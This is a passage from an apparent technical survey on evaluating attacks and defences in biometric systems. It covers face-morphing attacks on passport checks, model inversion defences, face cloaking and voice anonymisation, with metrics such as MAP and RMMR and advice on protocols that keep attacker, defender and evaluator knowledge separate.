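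A morph detector's EER is fitted to the test set, because finding the threshold where the two error rates are equal requires the correct labels of the test photographs. A passport office doesn't have such labels for the photographs it checks. Ramachandra and Li show how far the EER can be from the result at a fixed threshold. They used CLIP embeddings as a simple detector, which treated a passport photograph as a morph if its cosine distance from the live picture was above 0.2. CLIP's EER was 22.50%, but at this threshold it missed 92.50% of the morphs. DINOv2, another general-purpose image model, had an EER of 15.42% and missed 84.17%.

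These gaps overstate the problem for a carefully calibrated detector. Ramachandra and Li chose a threshold of 0.2 in advance and applied it to every model, although each model has its own typical range of distances. They therefore do not use these results to claim that their own method is better. A fairer comparison would set a separate threshold for each model using the ten validation people and keep it fixed for the 40 test people.

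## Tests in which the attacker knows too little

Most of the leaks described so far make an attack look too strong. The opposite error is to give the attacker less information than a real one would have, which makes a defence look strong. This error is harder to notice. If an attack recovers someone's face from a model, the model must have revealed it, but if the attack fails, the success rate does not show whether the defence removed the information or the attack was a poor choice.

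### Assuming that the design is known

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defence that depends on a secret design fails once somebody leaks or guesses the design, and researchers usually publish theirs. A test should therefore assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, how its owner trained it and how it processes each input. It need not assume that the attacker knows things that would stay secret in practice, such as the private training photographs or the random numbers the system draws for each input.

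An adaptive attack is one built with knowledge of the defence. Let $R(a,d)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and let $\mathcal A$ be all the attacks that the claimed attacker could build. The real risk is

$$R^*(d)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}R(a,d)\;\ge\;R(a_0,d),$$

where $a_0$ is a standard attack that existed before the defence. A new defence can lower $R(a_0,d)$ a great deal and leave $R^*(d)$ almost unchanged. Nobody can try every attack, so even a careful test gives only a lower bound on the risk.

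### Defences that only stopped the optimiser

Researchers learned from image classifiers that an attack can fail even when a slightly different image would fool the classifier. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value before classification. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent stops because it has no direction to follow.

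In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference that were said to withstand white-box attacks but had no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on gradients that were useless to the standard attacks. Using attacks that worked around this problem, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, which showed that the classifiers had been vulnerable all along.

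Defenders then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but these attacks can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences that had been tested this way and got around all of them. They chose the 13 to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not mean that every defence fails.

Some warning signs are visible without running a new attack. An attacker with full access to the target can do anything an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one has probably failed to optimise. Serrano and colleagues' attacks on deepfake detectors showed this pattern on Celeb-DF. An attack that may change an image without limit should also succeed every time, since it could replace the image with a different one.

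### Adapting the attack in model inversion

Smith and colleagues looked for the same problem in model inversion. They trained target models under 13 conditions, including eight practical defences and no defence, using two datasets and two architectures. They then changed only the loss and the learning rate of Plug & Play Attacks, keeping the same target models and face generator.

One of the new losses, negative label smoothing, makes a small change that can matter. Let $p$ be the target's confidence that a picture shows the chosen person. With ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score for that person is $p-1$. At a confidence of 0.99 this is only −0.01, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow. Negative label smoothing changes the gradient to about $p-1.05$, which is −0.06 at the same confidence and never reaches zero. Smith and colleagues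 tried both losses with a learning rate ten times the usual one.

The standard version of the attack uses a third loss, which its designers chose because the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. But a defence can make the optimisation fail in other ways. NegLS trains the target to be overconfident, which suppresses the gradients the attack needs. Trap-MID plants an artificial pattern for each person, so the attack reconstructs the pattern instead of the face.

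The table gives percentage success rates on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, as measured by the usual evaluator. The adaptive column gives the best result from the standard attack and the two new versions. The last two columns show how far each rate is below the undefended model's rate in the same column.

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Protection, standard | Protection, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
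| None | 82.3 | 96.9 | – | – |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 27.7 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3 | 49.2 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 43.2 | 37.9 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 42.2 | 9.6 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 | 70.4 | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 | 63.1 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 6.9 | 9.3 |

NegLS falls from first place among the eight defences to fifth, and Trap-MID loses most of its apparent benefit. RoLSS and its milder variant RoLSS-SSF keep nearly all of theirs, but they lower accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 94.3% for the undefended model to 88.6% and 86.9% respectively.

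The attack also improved by 14.6 points against the undefended model, so part of the increase against Trap-MID comes from better tuning in general rather than from knowing the defence. Smith and colleagues point out that Trap-MID leaks more under the adaptive attack than an undefended model does under the standard one, but this comparison changes both the attack and the defence. The comparison within each column is fairer, although the undefended model's rate is so close to 100% that it had little room to rise.

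On CelebA, the adaptive attack's success rate against NegLS was 35.9%, up only slightly from 34.0% for the original attack. The rate against the undefended model rose from 45.9% to 69.5%, so the apparent protection from NegLS nearly tripled. The rate against Trap-MID rose from 9.2% to 30.2%, still about 39 points below the undefended model. NegLS may protect people better on CelebA, or these two changes to the attack may not be the right ones for that dataset. MID did worse than no defence, with a success rate of 78.1% for the adaptive attack.

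The adaptive column slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve, because Smith and colleagues picked the best of three attacks after scoring them. A real attacker would have to choose without the evaluator's scores. This probably matters little on FaceScrub, where the version with negative label smoothing was strongest in ten of the 13 conditions, including NegLS and Trap-MID.

A more serious doubt is that the evaluator often accepts faces that look like somebody else, and a stronger optimiser could find more of those. But the average FaceNet distance to the real photographs also fell, from 1.217 to 0.796 for NegLS and from 0.980 to 0.777 for Trap-MID. Both new distances are slightly below the undefended model's 0.806 under the standard attack. The new reconstructions therefore seem to be better likenesses, although no human raters judged them.

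For NegLS, the standard attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time, although maps of the target's gradients during the attack clearly showed eyes, a nose and a mouth. The gradients still contained useful information, but the optimiser had failed to use it.

The designers of NegLS looked for stronger attacks. According to Smith and colleagues, they tried a higher learning rate and cross-entropy separately, but never together. A list of adaptive attacks can therefore look thorough and still miss a simple combination.

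### Cloaked photographs and the order of moves

An attacker may also know too little because the test ends too early. Face cloaking makes small changes to photographs before their owner posts them online, so that a company collecting them cannot use them to recognise the owner later. Here the cloak is the defence, and the company running the recogniser is the attacker. Shan, Wenger and colleagues released a cloaking tool called Fawkes in 2020, and Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues released another, LowKey, in 2021.

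The user has to move first. Let $x+\delta$ be the cloaked photograph and $x'$ an ordinary picture of the same person taken later. If the company uses recogniser $f_t$ with threshold $\tau_t$ at time $t$, the cloak protects the user until time $T$ only if

$$\cos\big(f_t(x+\delta),\,f_t(x')\big)\le\tau_t\quad\text{for every }t\le T.$$

The user chooses $\delta$ once, before most of these recognisers exist. The company can keep the photograph and try each new model on it until one works.

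Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey with this order of moves. In one scenario, the company knows nothing about cloaking and waits for better recognisers, which can undo the protection of pictures it collected years earlier. In another, it cloaks photographs itself with the public tool and trains a recogniser to identify faces despite the cloaking. The researchers also showed that a company could detect which photographs were cloaked.

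Updating a cloaking tool protects only photographs that people post afterwards, whereas the operator of a model under attack can ordinarily replace a weak model before the next attack. A cloak may still help against a company that never updates its recogniser, and a test on today's models is valid evidence for that claim. The same test is weak evidence that the cloak will protect a photograph that stays in a database for ten years.

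The order is reversed when someone alters a photograph to fool a recogniser already in use. The recogniser is fixed before the attacker acts, so a test should let the attacker adapt to it. In both cases, the party that acts later should know what the other has done.

### Graded attackers in voice anonymisation

An anonymised recording also cannot be changed once it is published. The VoicePrivacy challenges, a series of competitions for voice anonymisation software, therefore define attackers by how much they know.

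An ignorant attacker doesn't know that the voice is disguised. A lazy-informed attacker has the anonymisation software and uses it on their recordings of known speakers, so that both sides of the comparison sound alike. A semi-informed attacker, like the one in the LibriSpeech tests described earlier, also trains the speaker recognition network on anonymised speech. None of them knows the software's random choices for a particular recording, which correspond to the key in Kerckhoffs's rule.

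The 2020 challenge used all three attackers, but the organisers later ranked systems only by the semi-informed attack. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) covers the 36 systems that 13 teams entered in 2024. Six had an equal error rate (EER) of at least 40%, compared with 4.6% for the original speech. The best, which synthesises new speech from a transcript, reached 49.5%, so the attacker did barely better than guessing.

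One of the six shows how easily a test can weaken its attacker by accident. Each team anonymised the training recordings for the attack on its own system. The rules required teams to anonymise these recordings in the same way as the test recordings, but the team behind a system with an EER of 40.4% did not. The attacker may therefore have trained on a slightly different kind of anonymisation from the one it faced in the test.

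The semi-informed attacker was also limited to a fixed network with untuned settings, one kind of audio feature, and training speech from the system under attack. Knowing the defence is of little use to an attacker who lacks the means to exploit it, as Franzreb and colleagues found when a larger network detected clues that a smaller one had missed.

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited other teams to build better attacks on some of the 2024 systems. The best attacks lowered the EERs by 25% to 44% in relative terms, and the ranking of the systems changed.

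According to the discussion in the 2026 report, the four strongest systems in that contest fell to no lower than 20%, but according to the conclusion they fell below 20%. The discussion fits the published reductions better, since a fall of 44% from 40.4% would leave 22.6%. The conclusion may include later attacks.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, introduces a stronger semi-informed attacker. It starts from a large pretrained speech network, trains on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices and adapts to the system under attack. The plan also adds comparisons of men's voices with women's, which may be easier for the attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* gives results for three of the same anonymisers on the same development recordings.

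The new comparisons make up about half of all pairs of different speakers. To show how much they could explain, the middle column gives the EER that the 2024 attacker would have had if it had rejected all of them and the other similarity scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

| Anonymiser | 2024 attacker | 2024 attacker with the easy pairs added (calculated) | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
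| B3, synthesis from speech sounds | 25.2% | about 17% | 19.1% |
| B4, neural audio codec | 32.7% | about 22% | 18.0% |
| B5, quantised speech features | 34.4% | about 24% | 24.2% |

The calculation is an extreme case, because good anonymisation should hide some of the difference between men and women. Still, under these assumptions, the new pairs could account for the whole fall for B3 and B5, but only part of it for B4. Running both attackers on the same pairs would show how much the new attacker contributes.

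The 2026 plan also has a multilingual test, in which an attacker may know too little about some languages. One anonymiser, BM3, keeps the words but estimates the rhythm and pitch from the transcript. Its average EER over four languages is 40.5%, just enough for the highest privacy category. But its EER is 22.7% in English and 45.7% to 47.3% in French, Spanish and German.

BM3 may really work better in those three languages, partly because it makes more transcription errors in them and so removes some clues. The attacker may also be weaker there, since the converted voices it was trained on came from English audiobooks. A network with equally extensive training in each language would help separate these explanations.

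*Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026), a study of software that hides the words in a recording, distinguishes two kinds of informed attacker. Both know the software and its settings, but only one has trained on the kind of speech under attack, including some of the names that occur in it. A single scale from ignorant to informed would not show that difference.

### One question for both errors

Researchers can check for both errors by asking whether each party has the information it would have in the claimed situation, at the time it would act. One test can contain both errors. In the usual LibriSpeech evaluation, the attacker can recognise speakers by their books, which makes privacy look worse than it is because a real attacker often could not do this. The attacker also has to use a small network with untuned settings, which makes privacy look better than it is. An EER of 40% could then be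 close to the truth only because the two errors cancel, and correcting just one of them would make the estimate less accurate.

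## Evaluation protocols that separate attacker, defender and evaluator

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by deciding, before they make any attack images, what they want to claim and who may use which photographs and models. Face morphing is a good example for designing a protocol because it has its own metric, an international standard and two ongoing test programmes.

### The claim and what each party knows

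Suppose a team wants to claim that two people can share a passport at a border gate without knowing anything about its recognition system. This claim determines much of the experiment. The attackers have their own photographs and public software, they can't inspect the target system, and they succeed if the gate accepts both of them.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) recommends writing down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in advance. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) divides knowledge and capability into four dimensions, abbreviated as FAIL: which of the target's input features the attacker knows (features), how much they know about its learning algorithm (algorithms), which of its training examples they have (instances), and which features they can change (leverage). An attacker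 can be strong on one dimension and weak on another, for example by knowing a network's design but having none of its training photographs.

FAIL describes only the attacker, but information can also leak to the defender or the evaluator. Filling in the same four rows for all three parties gives a table like this one for the border gate:

| | Attackers | Gate operator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
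| Features | embeddings from public networks, none from the gate | embeddings from the gate's network | the gate's decisions |
| Algorithms | morphing software, public networks | the gate's network and threshold, fixed before the attack | a rule for success, fixed before the attack |
| Instances | photographs of the two people, public collections | the vendor's training photographs | new photographs of the two people, not used in the morph |
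| Leverage | the passport photograph | can refuse a photograph or a traveller | none |

The team then compares the experiment with the table. If the information a party has in the experiment differs from what its column lists, the result is evidence for a different claim. For a gate that runs a public network, the attackers' column would include that network, and a white-box test would be correct. In a test of a defence, the attackers' column has to include the defence so that the attackers can adapt to it.

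A table like this also shows when a claim goes beyond what was measured. Di Domenico and colleagues say that a successful morph has to convince the official who checks the application and has to match both people automatically, but their experiments test only the second condition.

The table's main limitation is that nobody knows exactly what a real attacker knows. A team can address this by testing two attackers, one with access to the target model and one without, and reporting the results separately. The table also can't show whether the researchers looked at the test data too early. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) lists this among ten common pitfalls, along with choosing settings on the test data and using unsuitable threat models.

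### Dividing people, photographs and models

The team should first divide the people into separate groups for developing the attack, setting thresholds and testing. It should then choose pairs to morph, taking both people in each pair from the same group. For each person in the test group, it should set aside some photographs for making morphs and others to stand in for images from the gate's camera. It should also assign each recognition model a role, so that no model both chooses the pairs and scores the resulting morphs.

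PN, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024), in *MorCode*, kept these two roles apart by using a commercial product to find people who looked alike, then leaving it out of the scoring to prevent bias. They could not afford licences for other commercial systems, so their three evaluators, ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, were all research networks with margin losses. The test therefore covered a narrow range of systems.

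Singh and Ramachandra (2022), in *Deep Composite Face Image Attacks*, used ArcFace both to choose the pairs of faces to morph and as one of four evaluators. Even so, FaceNet was the easiest network to fool. The test photographs may be a more serious problem. The 1,000 people in the study are synthetic faces from StyleGAN, and Singh and Ramachandra made a second photograph of each by changing the latent vector by $10^{-7}$. Visible flaws begin at about 0.1, so the second photograph must be almost a copy of the first, and testing a morph on it is close to testing the morph on its own source.

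One advantage of synthetic faces for this step is that a recogniser can't have trained on photographs of a person who doesn't exist. But the attack and the test may also share the generator, so the plan has to cover it like any other model.

Thresholds should be set on genuine photographs from outside the test collection. Ferrara and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection and tested morphs from another. Di Domenico and colleagues used the vendors' recommended thresholds for commercial systems and set the thresholds for three research networks on part of FRGC. A vendor's recommended threshold can't be fitted to the test, but its actual false match rate on the test population may differ from the nominal rate.

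The threshold group also has to be large enough. If a network wrongly accepts a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons between different people, the relative random error in the measured FMR is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Reducing this error to 20% takes 25,000 comparisons at an FMR of 0.1% and 250,000 at 0.01%. One photograph each of 225 people gives enough pairs for the first, and 708 people are enough for the second. These numbers are minimums because comparisons that share a person are not independent.

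Teams usually can't keep the training photographs of different networks separate. A team that downloads trained networks can't change which photographs were used, and often can't find out. If it can't find out, it should record the overlap between the training sets as unknown.

### Every surrogate against every target

The team should next test the morphs made with each surrogate on every target and report the results in one matrix. It should mark the cells where the surrogate and target are the same network, and those where the two are known to be related. At least one row should contain morphs made without a recogniser, as a baseline for how easily morphs fool each target.

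Hörmann, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Face Morphing*, illustrate why both kinds of cell are useful. They built morphs with a simple recognition network, and newer systems distinguished the morphs from the two contributors with only 55% to 70% accuracy. They also found that a system is particularly vulnerable when the attacker knows it. The first finding requires cells with different networks, and the second requires comparing those cells with ones where the networks are the same.

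A complete matrix allows a simple estimate of the second effect. Let $R_{st}$ be the success rate of morphs made with surrogate $s$ and scored by target $t$. Suppose that it is the sum of the surrogate's general strength $a_s$, the target's general weakness $b_t$ and a bonus $d$ when they are the same network:

$$R_{st}=a_s+b_t+d\cdot\mathbf 1[s=t].$$

If $k$ networks serve in both roles, each network has the same weight in the average of the diagonal cells as in the average of the others. The strengths and weaknesses therefore cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

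$$d=\frac1k\sum_s R_{ss}-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{s\ne t}R_{st}.$$

With only one surrogate, as in the worst-case morphs of Kelly and colleagues, the matrix has a single row, and the team must use the baseline to distinguish the surrogate's advantage from a weak target. The estimate of $d$ is also unreliable when rates are close to 100%.

Each column should also show how often the target rejects genuine photographs, because frequent rejections can make it look resistant to morphs, as Kessler and colleagues note. Scherhag and colleagues proposed a correction in 2017, the Relative Morph Match Rate:

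$$\mathrm{RMMR}=1-\big[(1-\mathrm{FNMR})-\mathrm{MMPMR}\big]=\mathrm{MMPMR}+\mathrm{FNMR}.$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the system's acceptance rates for genuine photographs and for morphs. An RMMR of 1 means the system accepts both equally often. One system might accept 40% of morphs and reject 30% of genuine photographs, while another accepts 65% and rejects 5%. Their MMPMRs differ by 25 percentage points, but both have an RMMR of 0.70.

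### Counting across systems and attempts

A matrix of average rates doesn't show whether the same morphs fool several systems. Morphing Attack Potential (MAP), the measure used to test Morph-PIPE, does. Ferrara and colleagues arrange it as a table, with a row for each required number of attempts $r$ and a column for each required number of systems $c$. If $q_F(M,k)$ is the number of photographs of contributor $k$ that system $F$ matches to morph $M$, then

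$$\mathrm{MAP}[r,c]=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\mathbf 1\Big[\min_k\big|\{F:q_F(M,k)\ge r\}\big|\ge c\Big].$$

This small example has four morphs, three systems and two test photographs of each contributor. Each cell gives the number of matches for the first contributor, then for the second.

| Morph | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| M2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
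| M3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| M4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

M1 matches both people at least once on all three systems. M2 does so only on A, and M4 never matches the second person. M3 is the awkward case, because A accepts only the first person and B only the second. The formula counts systems separately for each person, so M3 has one system for each and passes at $c=1$, although no single gate would let both people through. Requiring the same systems for both people gives lower values:

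| Attempts | Rule | At least 1 system | At least 2 systems | All 3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | formula as published | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| At least 1 | same systems for both people | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Both | formula as published | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Both | same systems for both people | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The published formula is appropriate when two people can each choose a different gate. A claim that both can pass the same gate requires the stricter version, and a study should state which version it used.

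MAP doesn't account for how the attacker made the morphs. If system A was the surrogate, M2 succeeds only against the network used to make it. Without A, the stricter version at $r=1$ and $c=1$ falls from 50% to 25%. A team making a claim about unknown systems should therefore calculate MAP without the surrogate and any systems known to be related to it.

On a real collection of 5,748 morphs, Ferrara and colleagues found that 39.6% matched both people in at least one of ten attempts on at least one of four networks, but only 1.3% did so on all four. When all ten attempts had to succeed, the figures were 7.6% for at least one network and 0.0% for all four. They attribute these low figures mainly to the three networks that reject many genuine photographs, and recommend choosing systems that work in different ways but are equally accurate. Such a panel is also likely to have a higher effective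 number of independent models.

MAP can show that one morphing tool is stronger against a single system while another works against more systems. In the same collection, C02 produced a higher share of morphs that fooled at least one network than C05 did (51.6% to 38.2%), but C05 produced a higher share that fooled all four (1.9% to 0.9%). The second comparison is based on only about six successful morphs from C02 and 26 from C05, so it is much less certain than the first.

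Singh and Ramachandra proposed Generalised Morphing Attack Potential (G-MAP) to reduce the table to one number. It also allows for different numbers of attempts per morph, combines several types of morph and accounts for attempts in which the system fails to capture a usable face. With $D$ for the set of morph types, $P$ for the paired attempts and $\mathcal M_d$ for the morphs of type $d$, the formula is

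$$\text{G-MAP}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\min_l\frac{1}{|P||\mathcal M_d|}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf 1\big[\text{all contributors to }j\text{ pass in attempt }i\text{ on }l\big]\,\big(1-\mathrm{FTAR}(i,l)\big).$$

FTAR is the failure-to-acquire rate. If 60% of captured attempts pass but the camera fails in 10% of all attempts, the result is 54%. Taking the minimum over systems protects against one kind of circularity, because the result cannot exceed the success rate on the most resistant system not used in the attack.

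Descriptions of the metric don't all match this formula. *MLSD-GAN* (2024) describes the calculation across systems as a logical AND, and PN and colleagues count a morph as a threat only if it deceives all the systems. Suppose one system accepts the first and second of four morphs, and another accepts the second and third. Each accepts 50%, so the minimum is 50%, but only 25% of the morphs fool both.

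Averaging over morph types can also hide the strongest attack. Singh and Ramachandra tested 526 ways of combining parts of two faces. Combinations with few parts were weak, while those with five or six were much stronger. An attacker would use the best combination, so the average understates what they could achieve.

MAP is now part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*, first published in August 2025. The standard covers face, iris and finger images and presents MAP as a measure of how well a class of morphing attacks can deceive one or more systems. It also notes that evaluating a system's resistance "is not a security evaluation", so a MAP value doesn't certify a border gate as safe or unsafe.

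### Hidden data and undisclosed systems

People who develop attacks and defences become familiar with a public dataset over time, even if it is carefully split. Two programmes therefore keep their test photographs hidden. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, whose latest report dates from January 2026, tests software that developers submit. It covers morph detectors, recognisers designed to resist morphs and, in a new track, programs that try to recover the original faces from a morph.

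The other programme, the University of Bologna's *Bologna Online Evaluation Platform (BOEP)*, tests detectors. *Evaluating Morphing Attack Detectors* (Pellegrini, 2024) reports that submitted programs run without an internet connection and receive the photographs in random order. The lack of a connection stops a program from sending the photographs out, and the random order stops it from recognising them by their position.

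Neither programme has a track for new attacks, so the designer of a morphing method can't submit it for a score. They could instead offer their morphs to NIST as test material, as the University of Lincoln did in 2020, or find a laboratory with access to hidden photographs and commercial systems.

Keeping the test photographs hidden also doesn't guarantee that the test is unfamiliar to a detector. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that detectors working from a single image generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection. NIST had kept the source photographs hidden, but the university had also developed the method used to make the morphs, so the traces left by the software were probably not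 new to the detector.

Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported in 2026 that unfamiliar methods are still a problem for detectors of this kind. A leading detector that compares the passport photograph with a second image now catches about 72% of morphs at the same 1% false alarm rate.

Repeated submissions can leak information about hidden data even if nobody sees a photograph. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a detector, each with a true false alarm rate of 10%. One of Bologna's test sets has 300 genuine photographs, so each measured rate would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 7.3% on average without being any better than the others. Versions of one detector make similar mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but a developer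 who keeps adjusting the best version can increase it.

NIST allows one submission every four months, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tuning to the test data as one reason for the limit. The Bologna platform also restricts submissions, but its participants decide which results to publish. By January 2024, it had published 19 results from the 174 single-image detectors it had evaluated, and 30 from the 282 detectors that compare two images. The published results may therefore be better than those of a typical submission. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2018), developers cannot participate anonymously and results are attributed to them by name, which makes poor results harder to hide.

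Another remedy is to test old submissions on new data. In March 2026, NIST added more than 2,000 unreleased prints to ELFT (2026), its evaluation of software for matching fingerprints from crime scenes, and ran all active algorithms on them. Developers could not have tuned their existing submissions to those results. However, the project that produced the prints also led to a public research database, so developers may already have been familiar with this type of image.

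Hidden tests are also difficult to reproduce. Outside researchers can't check individual errors, and a commercial product may change or disappear before they repeat the experiment. Naming a vulnerable product also carries a risk, which is why Ferrara and colleagues avoided commercial systems. A team can partly make up for the reproducibility problem by running the same attack on a public collection and releasing the morphs, their scores and the code.

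### Arc2Morph on commercial systems

Arc2Morph shows why an attack's success isn't necessarily an artefact just because its generator uses a recogniser. Di Domenico and colleagues compute an ArcFace embedding of each person and convert both into inputs for CLIP, a model that links text and images. They blend the results and pass them to Arc2Face, a generator designed to produce faces from ArcFace embeddings. They don't adjust individual morphs to raise a recogniser's score.

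Three undisclosed commercial systems scored the morphs. The table gives the percentage of morphs that matched both people for Arc2Morph and for C02, the landmark tool that fooled all three systems most often in both single-photograph tests.

| Test photographs | Morphs | At least 1 system | At least 2 systems | All 3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEI, one per person | Arc2Morph | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
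| FEI, one per person | C02 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 95.9 |
| ONOT, one per person | Arc2Morph | 97.6 | 86.5 | 63.6 |
| ONOT, one per person | C02 | 94.1 | 86.7 | 74.0 |
| Made with Arc2Face, at least 1 of 10 must match | Arc2Morph | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Made with Arc2Face, all 10 must match | Arc2Morph | 99.8 | 96.5 | 84.3 |

The 98.7% on FEI, a public collection of real faces, is strong evidence of transfer, since none of the three systems was used to make the morphs. It isn't strong evidence that ArcFace improved the attack, because C02 reached 95.9% without a recogniser. The FEI landmark morphs also include both equal blends and 30-to-70 blends, while Arc2Morph blends equally by default. If all its test morphs were equal blends, that could explain its lead, since Ferrara and colleagues found that equal blends succeed about twice as often as 30-to-70 blends.

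ONOT contains synthetic people. With one ONOT photograph per person, three of the six landmark tools did better than Arc2Morph against all three systems. When the test photographs came from Arc2Face, which also generates Arc2Morph's morphs, Arc2Morph had the highest attack potential, and 84.3% of its morphs matched all ten photographs of both people on all three systems. Matching all ten is at least as hard as matching any one, so the extra attempts can't explain why this figure is 21 percentage points higher than with a single ONOT photograph. Di Domenico and colleagues say that the shared generator partly explains the high rates.

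They also tested two hidden collections on six systems, the three commercial ones plus MagFace, AdaFace and CurricularFace. One collection has photographs from real border gates, including those at the Lisbon and Athens airports. Arc2Morph had the highest attack potential on both collections, but the results appear only as summary curves. The landmark methods in these tests were three retouched versions of a single tool, C05, and did not include C02. The curves therefore support the claim that Arc2Morph outperforms those three versions, but not that it outperforms landmark morphing in general.

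Arc2Morph's designers belong to the department that runs the Bologna platform, so the hidden collections were not fully separate from them. There is no sign that they tuned the attack to those photographs. They chose between four ways of blending identities using the FEI and ONOT faces, so that choice is less likely to have biased the hidden results than the results on FEI and ONOT. An independent laboratory could remove the remaining doubt by running the published code on its own photographs.

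The commercial systems may also share something with ArcFace, such as training photographs or a loss function. The ONOT results allow a rough check. If the three systems accept morphs at equal rates, the shares of morphs that fool one, two or three of them imply an average correlation between their decisions of about 0.21 for Arc2Morph and 0.48 for C02. The systems therefore don't agree unusually often on morphs made from ArcFace embeddings. A common weakness is still possible, because one that affects nearly every morph would raise all three success rates without making the systems agree more about which morphs to accept.

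### The steps applied to one study

Imagine a team that makes morphs by inverting two public networks, A and B. It tests them on both networks, on an unrelated public network C and on a commercial system D. The team set the thresholds on separate people and made landmark morphs from the same 500 pairs as a baseline. These are invented success rates in per cent, with asterisks where the surrogate is also the target:

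| Morphs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, no recogniser | 60 | 70 | 58 | 66 |
| Made with A | 92* | 78 | 64 | 71 |
| Made with B | 80 | 93* | 65 | 72 |

The 92% supports a claim about an attacker who knows that the gate uses A, but it would be misleading as an estimate for an unknown gate. The two marked cells average 92.5%, compared with 79% when A and B exchange roles. Using the target as the surrogate therefore raises the average by about 13.5 points for these two networks.

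The result on D supports the claim that the attack works on one commercial system without access to it, but the claim that it works better than landmark morphing needs more evidence. With 500 morphs in each group, the five-point difference between 71% and 66% has a 95% margin of error of nearly six points if the results are independent. The team should compare the two methods pair by pair, which may narrow the margin, and account for people who appear in several pairs, which may widen it.

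Suppose that 52% of the morphs made with A fool both C and D in at least one attempt per person. This figure shows how many morphs work on both systems, which the separate rates for C and D cannot establish. Because it covers only two systems, the team would need to test more products, preferably from vendors with different training data, before generalising to commercial systems as a group.

If the team chooses B over A because B scored one point higher on D, it has used D to develop the attack, so D's 72% is no longer a clean test result for B. An outside laboratory could run B once on hidden photographs and on a system the team has never tried. A high score there would support the claim about an unknown gate.

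None of these results shows that the two people could obtain the passport. To test that, the team would have to mix the morphs with genuine photographs, show them to officials who check applications, and measure how often the officials accept each kind.
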